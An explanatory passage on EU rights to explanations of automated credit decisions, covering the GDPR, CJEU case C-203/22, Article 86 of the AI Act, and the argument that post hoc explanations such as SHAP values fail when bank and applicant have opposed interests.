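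The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that are made without real human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court set out what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation is meant to let the person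 understand the decision well enough to challenge it.

The judgment suggests that a company could explain to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, though it doesn't prescribe a method. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the high-income renter whom the bank refused, "you would have been approved if you owned your home" would fit the suggestion well. The applicant's SHAP values, 0.20 for income and −0.20 for home ownership, wouldn't fit it well because they don't show which change would reverse the refusal.

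A company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't automatically put trade secrets first.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI systems, even if the decisions aren't fully automated. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other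 EU law doesn't already provide it.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The list of rules that would be postponed includes the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. If that definition is not yet in force, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86.

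### When the provider and the recipient disagree

Both rights leave the explanation to the organisation that made or used the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this is a poor arrangement when the two sides have opposed interests. A developer debugging their own model wants to know the truth about it, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would rather defend the refusal and the applicant would rather overturn it.

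The argument depends on the bank's freedom to choose the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the background data. Different choices give different explanations, and often no agreed standard determines which is correct. The bank can therefore choose an explanation that suits it without saying anything false, and the applicant, who sees only the result, can't tell. A provider can also deliberately make such explanations misleading.

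The loan model shows that an accurate explanation may not tell an applicant how to get approved. Low income alone guarantees the low-income renter's refusal, and so does renting alone. If the bank's explanation mentioned only income, it would be accurate, but an applicant who then earned more and reapplied while still renting would score 0.5 and be refused again.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner would need access to the model to check the explanation, and with that access could test the model directly, without needing the explanation. They conclude that post hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuited to achieving the law's aim of transparency in such disputes.

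The conclusion is convincing for attributions, since an applicant can do little with a SHAP value that they can't reproduce. It is less convincing for a statement such as "you would have been approved if you owned your home", because running the bank's model once shows whether the statement is true, however the bank found it. The bank could still choose which true statement to give, so an examiner would also have to look for changes the bank left out.

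An explanation can also help an applicant decide whether to complain, before any examiner is involved. If a bank says it refused someone because they rent, but they own their home, they can correct the record without knowing anything about the model.
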